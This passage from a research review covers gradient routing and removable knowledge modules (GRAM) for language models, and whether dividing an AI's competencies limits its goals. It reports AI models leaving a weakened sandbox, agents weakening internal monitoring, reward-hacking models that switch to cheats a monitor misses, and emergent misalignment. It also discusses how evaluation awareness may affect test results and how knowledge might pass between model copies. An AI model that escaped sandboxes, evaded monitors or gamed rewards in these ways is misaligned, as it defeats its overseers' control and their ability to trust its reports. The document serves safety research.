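Now suppose an unlabeled psychology text arrives after B has learned the subject, and training on it can update both modules. The output is already 1, so there is no error to correct and A learns nothing about psychology. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once a module handles a subject, it reduces the error on unlabeled texts about that subject, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn. Filtering lacks this protection because a network trained without the labeled texts learns as much as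 it can from the texts the labels missed.

Cloud and colleagues first tried routing on handwritten digits. Their network compressed each image into 32 numbers and then reconstructed it. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to the other 16, and penalized large values. To test the split, they trained a separate network to reconstruct all ten digits from the second 16 numbers alone. It could reconstruct 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

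When the researchers trained an ordinary network on only half of the digits, its compressed images still contained enough information to reconstruct the others, so leaving out data would not have achieved the same separation.

Routing can also affect unlabeled data. In a language model, the researchers routed only the word "California" to one of the numbers that pass between layers, but words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that number. This is useful when labels are incomplete, but a module might also absorb related knowledge that engineers wanted to keep elsewhere.

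The early method damaged general ability. In a model with 700 million parameters, the researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to one module. Switching off that module raised the loss by 1.7 on biology texts and by 1.9 on ordinary web text, which would have ruined the model without repairs. They repaired it with 32 steps of training on web text, then tried to restore its knowledge of virology using two documents. The loss remained 0.18 above its original level on biology texts but only 0.03 above it on web text, so the module had held some knowledge specific to biology.

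### A removable biology module

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced this damage with selective gradient masking. They calculate all the corrections normally and then apply the mask directly to the parameters, in every layer. The earlier method's masks also distorted the corrections for other parameters and let unwanted texts change some that engineers meant to keep. For a model with a removable biology module, the new rules are:

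| Text | Parameters that process it | Parameters it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as biology | All | Only the biology module |
| Labeled as another subject | All except the biology module | All except the biology module |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

Under the second rule, the rest of the network learns to work without the module, so switching the module off later does less harm. The third rule allows for uncertain labels, which are common because nobody can check billions of documents by hand. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier that O'Brien's team used finds 98% of the hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous.

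To measure the effect of missing labels, researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted competency. They left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabeled. With the Spanish parameters switched off, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or about 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. This percentage, the leakage, stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabeled, and it was lower in larger models. Training on unlabeled Spanish text mostly changed the Spanish parameters, as absorption would predict.

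They also trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where biology accounts for 3.7% of the text. The biology module had 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer and one of the 32 attention heads, which are parts of a layer that let the network use information from earlier in a text. For comparison, they used a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

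The next table shows how many fine-tuning steps it took to restore biology ability to an ordinary model's level, and how much ability was lost in other subjects. The loss is expressed as training computation, so a loss of 5% means that an ordinary model trained with 5% less computation would have done equally well.

| Method | Steps to restore biology | Loss in general subjects | Loss in related subjects |
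|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 325 | −10% | 7% |
| Strict filter | 350 | −15% | 67% |
| Selective masking | 350 | 5% | 38% |

The filters' losses in general subjects are negative because they replaced biology with more text about other things. RMU, a method that corrupts a finished model's representations of an unwanted subject, withstood only 50 steps of retraining, or 13 million tokens of biology. Masking withstood 92 million, about two thirds of the number of biology tokens in the original training set. Part of this resistance may have come from the masked model's slightly weaker general ability. When the researchers compared it with filtered models of equal general ability, the later part of its recovery matched that of the weak filter.

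Even with the module on, the same model did only as well at biology as an ordinary model with 85% less training. This matters only to engineers who want to use the model's knowledge of biology as well as be able to remove it. Letting biology texts change some shared parameters and enlarging the module reduced this loss to 30%, but also weakened removal. With the module off, the loss in biology was 88%, compared with 99% under the stricter rules.

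If developers can find a good compromise, they get two models from one training run. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) counts this as an advantage over filtering, since developers could offer the full model to trusted users and the reduced one to everyone else.

### One core and several modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several domains at once. They call their method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. It starts from a transformer, the design behind most language models. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, made up of attention heads, and a feed-forward part, which processes the result at each position separately. GRAM keeps the attention part as it is and adds small modules beside the feed-forward part, one for each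 special domain. The original feed-forward part becomes the core and is always on. The output of the combined feed-forward layer is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the core and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off.

In GRAM, the label on the data determines which module is on during training, and the people who deploy the model decide afterward. GRAM has no learned router like the component that sends sentence fragments to specialist networks in Drexler's translation example.

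A virology text, for example, passes through the core and the virology module. The module learns from every such text, but the core learns from only a chosen fraction of them. The core always learns from general text, and occasionally a randomly chosen module is turned on and learns from it too. This trains the core to work with a module on or off. Modules that are off neither process the text nor change.

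Engineers then give each user a capability profile, a list of the domains that user may use. They turn on the core and the listed modules and ablate the rest. With four modules, one training run supports 2⁴ = 16 profiles. If chemistry and psychology had their own modules, the gripper's operators could turn on chemistry for the system that chooses a polymer and psychology for the system that talks to the operators.

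The main experiment trained a model with 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. Another 40 million tokens, about 0.25% of the data, came from each of four special domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. The general data included ordinary scientific papers in the same format as the special ones, so that the modules' measured effect would not include teaching the model what a paper looks like.

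### Comparing the modules with filtering

Roland and colleagues measure success by a compute ratio. They train an ordinary model on all the data and record its loss in each domain as training proceeds. If L(s) is that model's loss after s steps, then a model that reaches a loss of ℓ has a compute ratio of

L⁻¹(ℓ) / L⁻¹(ℓ₀)

where ℓ₀ is the ordinary model's final loss. Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps, and a model without its virology module predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary one did after 4,000. Its ratio for virology is then 0.4. Engineers want ratios near 1 for general text and permitted domains, and low ratios for removed ones. But a ratio of 0.4 doesn't mean that a model has 40% of the skill, because training usually lowers the loss fastest at the start.

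A smaller test used 26-million-parameter models and two million children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics had their own modules, and the other 44 formed the general data. The table gives average compute ratios. Its last column gives the ratios for the removed topics after the researchers tried to restore them with a little fine-tuning.

| Method | General stories | Permitted topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
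|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separately filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

One GRAM model thus did almost exactly what five filtered models did, with a small loss of general ability. In one story, a boy, Samuel, hears a strange whirring outside. When the module for alien encounters is on, the model writes that he finds a small alien in his yard, and when the module is off, Samuel finds tiny robots. The removed topics still have a ratio of 0.77 because most of what makes a story predictable is common to all topics, and the core had learned it.

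The 800-million-parameter model gave similar results on real data. With the virology module on, its ratio in virology was about 0.98, and its general ability stayed close to the ordinary model's whichever module was on. With modules off, it matched filtered models in the removed domains, and training it took a fifth of the computation needed to train all of those models. The attempt to restore the removed domains used about half a million tokens from each. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, while an unlearning method lost most of its effect. Roland and colleagues designed this test to represent an attacker with limited means, and they expect more data or computation to restore part of the knowledge even in filtered models.

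Instead of using GRAM, engineers can train a general model on filtered data, freeze it, and then train a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each special domain. The adapters did about as well as GRAM in the main test. GRAM did clearly better when the researchers removed half of the labels in a test on models with 400 million parameters. Its ratio in the removed domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters, though its ratio for general text was slightly lower (0.96 against 0.99).

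Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size in the removed domains. They suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language from virology papers, which the core can learn from other text, while large models learn more about viruses. In their shorter account of the work, they add that larger models still perform better in the removed domains than smaller ones do. That absolute performance matters more than the widening gap to anyone worried about what a system could do with its remaining knowledge of virology.

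Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any production model and isn't sure it ever will, according to its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. The experiments measured how well models predict text, not how well they carry out tasks. Nobody has yet shown that the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

### What the modules still share

The attention layers and the core serve every domain and are hard to do without. Roland and colleagues also tested DEMix, an older design in which each domain has its own module and no common core is always on. In the stories test, DEMix's ratios were 0.25 for general stories and 0.18 for permitted topics, because each module had to learn basic language from its own small share of the data.

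How much the core learns from special texts is a setting that engineers choose. Anthropic's simplified description has the general parameters frozen while a model learns virology, but in the 800-million-parameter experiment those texts still changed the core about half the time. The stories test shows what happens at the two extremes:

| Special texts that also change the core | General stories | Permitted topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
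|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| All | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Sharing makes the model better at everything, including the topics that engineers want to remove. To get a cleaner separation, they have to give up some of the model's ability, as in the Wikipedia experiment.

This is a bigger problem for a gripper designer that should know little about people. Virology papers are rare, and a program can recognize them fairly easily, whereas ordinary text of every kind teaches some psychology. The core would learn psychology from that text, and removing a module trained on psychology textbooks might leave most of that knowledge in place. None of the domains in these experiments was mixed so thoroughly with ordinary text. Roland and colleagues accept that no method may be able to separate competencies that overlap this much. Cloud and colleagues hope that routing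 could isolate a smaller part of an entangled subject than a filter would have to delete, but they don't claim it avoids the trade-off.

GRAM also doesn't separate modules that are on at the same time. Their outputs add together, so the next layer's attention, core and modules all receive the sum. When Roland and colleagues turned on all four modules, the model performed as well in virology as it did with only the virology module on, although it had never trained with all four on. Adapters interfered with one another in the same test. GRAM's result helps users who need several domains, but a system designing a gripper with both mechanics and psychology on could use both in the same plan. The modules limit the knowledge available to a system. Limiting its search would take another mechanism, such as turning psychology off while the system works on the shape of the fingers.

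Switching off a module removes only stored knowledge. Shilov and colleagues expect masked models to be vulnerable to information in the prompt, as filtered models are. In a forum discussion of Roland and colleagues' work, a reader asked whether the method would still be useful once models can work out missing knowledge or keep learning after training. Someone replied that developers who run a model themselves can monitor its prompts, and that a system that has to work out virology from its prompt needs more computation than one that already knows it. Monitoring would be harder if the information came from the task itself, as with the gripper designer's file of approved and rejected designs.

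The boundaries between modules also follow the categories used in the labels. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) avoids broad domains by giving each source, such as a single Wikipedia article, its own pseudo-random set of neurons from a shared pool. Engineers can then remove what the model learned from one source, but to remove psychology they would still need a list of every source the model learned it from.

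Absorption makes missing labels less harmful, but Shilov and Roland's teams mostly tested it by removing labels at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss texts of a particular kind. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides some encouraging evidence about such errors, though it applies routing to cheating instead of knowledge. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for solving number puzzles, and used a monitor that recognized only one of several ways to cheat. When they penalized the cheating that the monitor detected, the model learned another way to cheat and used it in about 26% of its answers. When they instead let flagged answers change only a removable module, and then switched that module off, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero.

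Nobody has shown that these methods work for a broad competency such as psychology. If a classifier recognized psychology textbooks but missed sales manuals, the psychology module might absorb what the manuals teach about persuasion, or the core might learn it and keep it after the module was removed.

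## Whether separating competencies limits goals

The experiments with removable modules measure what a model knows after engineers switch a module off. They don't test which competencies an AI can use to pursue a goal, which is what the case for dividing its competencies depends on. A model without its virology module predicts virology papers badly, but nobody has given such a model a task that knowing virology would make easier and checked whether it got the knowledge some other way.

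### Absent, switched off or off limits

Suppose the gripper designer is working on the shape of the fingers, and knowing its operators' tastes would help it win approval. How well a partition protects the operators depends on where the AI's skill at predicting people is at that moment.

The AI may lack a competency because it never learned it. Data filtering comes close to achieving this for narrow subjects such as biological threats, and Drexler's audited curricula are meant to achieve it. The AI then can't use the competency to pursue any goal, wherever the goal arose, but the operators also lose its permitted uses. The AI may also gain the competency during a long task, since it may learn about its operators as it works.

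Alternatively, the AI might have a psychology module that the operators switch off before work on the fingers begins, as GRAM allows. When Roland and colleagues raised the number of modules from 4 to 20 in their test on children's stories, the separation weakened only a little. As they turned a module's output up from zero to full strength, the competency gradually returned and general ability stayed the same.

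Switching a module off keeps it from contributing to a plan in only one running copy of the model. If another copy has psychology switched on so that it can talk to the operators, the copy doing the design work could query it about which of two finger shapes the operators would prefer. Switching a module off therefore limits a goal only if somebody also controls what information the copies exchange.

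The hardest arrangement is to keep a competency active but off limits to a particular goal. Suppose one system does the whole job and needs psychology to write safety instructions that technicians will follow. It could use the same knowledge to decide which test results to leave out of its report. The operators want the instructions but not the omissions, and the system may produce both at about the same time.

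Domaining's limit on search requires this, and no existing training method provides it. GRAM does not separate modules that are active at the same time, and path-specific objectives leave the knowledge available for any other goal. Developers can also instruct or train a model not to use a competency for some purpose, but the model is then only refraining from something it could still do.

### A narrow lesson that spreads

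Separating an AI's competencies also does not establish where its goals are. The closest evidence concerns dispositions, or tendencies to behave in a certain way across many tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of its answers to 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance.

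In a control experiment, Betley's team presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, and the broad change largely disappeared. The model learned to write the same flaws both times, so the skill itself can't explain the malicious answers. The apparent intention behind the code seems to matter more.

The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law and science. A model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Rewarding a model for wrong answers had the same effect as training it on them. Since a reward is a single number and carries little information about how to misbehave, Wang and colleagues suspect that training draws on a representation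 of bad behavior that the model already has.

A model trained on insecure code appears to learn general misbehavior more easily than it learns to write insecure code and nothing more. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, cite work by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for confined misalignment by varying the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning. They found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well and left the model better behaved elsewhere, though a different method might still find one. Broad misalignment is perhaps easier to learn because "behave badly" is a simpler rule than "behave badly, but only when writing code".

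### How far the effect reaches

Misalignment spreads unevenly. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code or bad advice, then tested them on 822 varied prompts. They measured how far each prompt lay from the training data in the original model's internal representation. Answers to more distant prompts were less misaligned, with an average correlation of −0.73. Putting the same training content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced the misalignment by about half on average. An AI gripper designer that learned to slant its test reports might therefore slant its safety instructions too, but choose polymers much as before.

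Other results make the effect look more fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Nadaf, using a model with 14 billion parameters, could not reproduce the contrast between plain insecure code and insecure code presented as part of a security course. Versions trained on the plain code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational code did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) still describes the reason for the broad spread as contested.

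Several studies attribute this at least partly to structures that different domains share. Nadaf had the 14-billion-parameter model read the same answers twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one, and recorded how the numbers passing between its layers differed. In four unrelated domains, the differences lay largely along the same few directions. When Nadaf removed these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the shared directions to the original model, which had received no harmful training, raised its share of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%.

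Removing the directions also eliminated the bad advice that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. The experiment therefore shows that the local and general tendencies depend on something in common, but not that engineers can keep one and delete the other. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also found evidence of a shared basis. Deleting parameters that the researchers had identified in one harmful domain often reduced the broad misalignment caused by training on another.

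Li and colleagues dispute that there is a single general direction. In one model, the directions they extracted after training on bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), while those for bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. There may be several structures, each shared across similar kinds of training data.

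### Goals in a shared core

One such structure is enough to cause trouble in a divided AI if it lies in the part that every domain uses. In GRAM, every domain uses the core and the attention heads. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that three of the five highest-ranked attention-head locations were the same in every misaligned model. If the core acquires a bad disposition or a goal, it will affect every combination of modules.

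Suppose training rewards the gripper designer for approval, and the core learns to please whoever judges its work. Switching off the psychology module would make the core worse at pleasing people, but it would still try to. This reduction in ability is a real gain, and it is what a partition promises, since the proposal is to limit the means a goal can use rather than to choose the goal. But the core may know enough psychology to flatter an operator without any module.

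Experiments on emergent misalignment give reason to doubt that freezing the core while each module learns would protect it. Researchers have produced this misalignment with LoRA adapters, which leave the original parameters fixed, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that a single adapter of the smallest kind is enough. The adapter can push the core's internal numbers in a direction the core already uses, without changing the core itself.

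A programming module that had learned from insecure code could alter answers about medicine or money while it was on. Switching it off should remove its influence, but testing the psychology module alone would not reveal what happens when the programming module is also on. Engineers would have to test the combinations they intend to use. Ten modules have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible on/off combinations.

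The tendency of dispositions to spread can also help engineers. Ward and colleagues routed answers flagged as cheating into a removable module and found that the module's effect sometimes extended to other kinds of cheating in other environments, so it had apparently captured something more general than the flagged examples. Labeling by behavior might therefore separate some dispositions that labeling by subject would miss. The method needs a monitor that catches at least some of the bad behavior, so it would have nothing to route if a goal produced only good behavior during training.

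### Fewer off-task means without a partition

Developers can also change a model's behavior without changing its competencies. Wang and colleagues used only 200 harmless examples to suppress the misalignment that followed training on insecure code. Rao and colleagues found, however, that such rapid recoveries largely disappeared in their own experiments once they controlled for answer length.

Stronger evidence comes from the newest models. In November 2026, Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from everything around it. Most of the tasks could be solved only by going outside, so a model that respected the limit usually had to leave its task unfinished. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives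 the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 used such means about a seventh as often as Mythos 5.1, yet it roughly doubled its results when Mozilla used both models to look for security flaws in Firefox, so lost ability doesn't explain the fall. Anthropic had not applied GRAM to any production model when it described the method, so the fall presumably came from other changes in training. If developers can get this much restraint from a model that keeps all its competencies, the advantage of a partition must lie in the remaining 3.1% and in situations the tests don't cover.

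Those situations may matter a great deal, because Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than earlier Claude models did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a separate audit in which an automated judge linked the model's awareness of a test to one of its choices in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has published little about how this awareness changes the model's behavior, so nobody can say how much of the 3.1% figure depends on it. By contrast, a module that has been switched off stays off whether or not the model believes it is being tested.

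How restrained a model is also depends on how it interprets its instructions. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's internal monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

### An experiment that would test the proposal

A direct test needs a model with labeled modules, a task that a forbidden module would make easier, and a way to detect when and how the model uses that module's competency. Psychology would be a poor forbidden domain because the core learns so much of it from ordinary text. Researchers could instead invent a laboratory and write documents about its reviewers' tastes, for example that they favor blue pads and distrust long reports. If only these labeled documents contain the facts, and training on them changes only the reviewer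 module, the core can get the facts only from that module.

The model would then answer newcomers' questions about the reviewers, which requires the reviewer module, and design a gripper that a simulated reviewer accepts or rejects. It would be allowed to use its knowledge of the reviewers only for the answers. Because the model does both jobs in the same run, the researchers can't simply switch the module off.

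Studies that tell a model to ignore everything after a certain date are a useful precedent. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) includes 689 questions that never mention events after that date but whose answers depend on them. For example, the answer to a question about demand for air travel might depend on a pandemic. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) kept only questions that every tested model answered correctly without the restriction, so that a model that didn't know the answer could not be mistaken for one that followed the instruction. The gripper experiment likewise needs to check that the model can describe the reviewers' tastes when asked.

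To measure forbidden use, the researchers would run the design job with the reviewer module on and again with it off. They would do this with a reviewer who has the invented tastes, and with one who checks only the measurements. If A is the approval rate with the first reviewer and B the rate with the second, then

forbidden use = (A_on − A_off) − (B_on − B_off)

The second difference removes any general benefit of having another module on. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

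| Reviewer | Module on | Module off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the invented tastes | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Checks only measurements | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Forbidden use would then add 16 percentage points to the approval rate. This figure measures how much the competency helped, not how often the model used it. To count how often, the researchers could replay each run with the same random choices but with the module off during the design job. A run counts as forbidden use if the replayed design suits the reviewer's tastes less well than the original. This method doesn't rely on the model's own account.

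The knowledge could reach the design through the network's layers, the model's notes to itself, or a question to another copy. Cutting one route at a time would show which the model uses. Since the model might switch to another route when one is cut, the researchers would also have to cut them in combination, which makes 2³ = 8 versions of the experiment.

Researchers testing the proposed partition would compare a model under it with an unrestricted model, a model only instructed not to use the forbidden knowledge, and a model trained not to use it. The comparison with the trained model is the most informative because developers already use this kind of training. It should include runs in which an honest design can't win approval, since Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues saw far more shortcuts when they blocked the official procedure.

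The researchers could then fine-tune every version on a narrow set of dishonest test reports and repeat the measurements. If forbidden use rose sharply in the version trained to show restraint but stayed near zero in the partitioned version, the partition would have limited what a model with a bad disposition could use. If the partitioned model began passing information about the reviewers' tastes through its notes instead of its layers, and approval rose just as much, the partition would have changed only how the model passed that information along.
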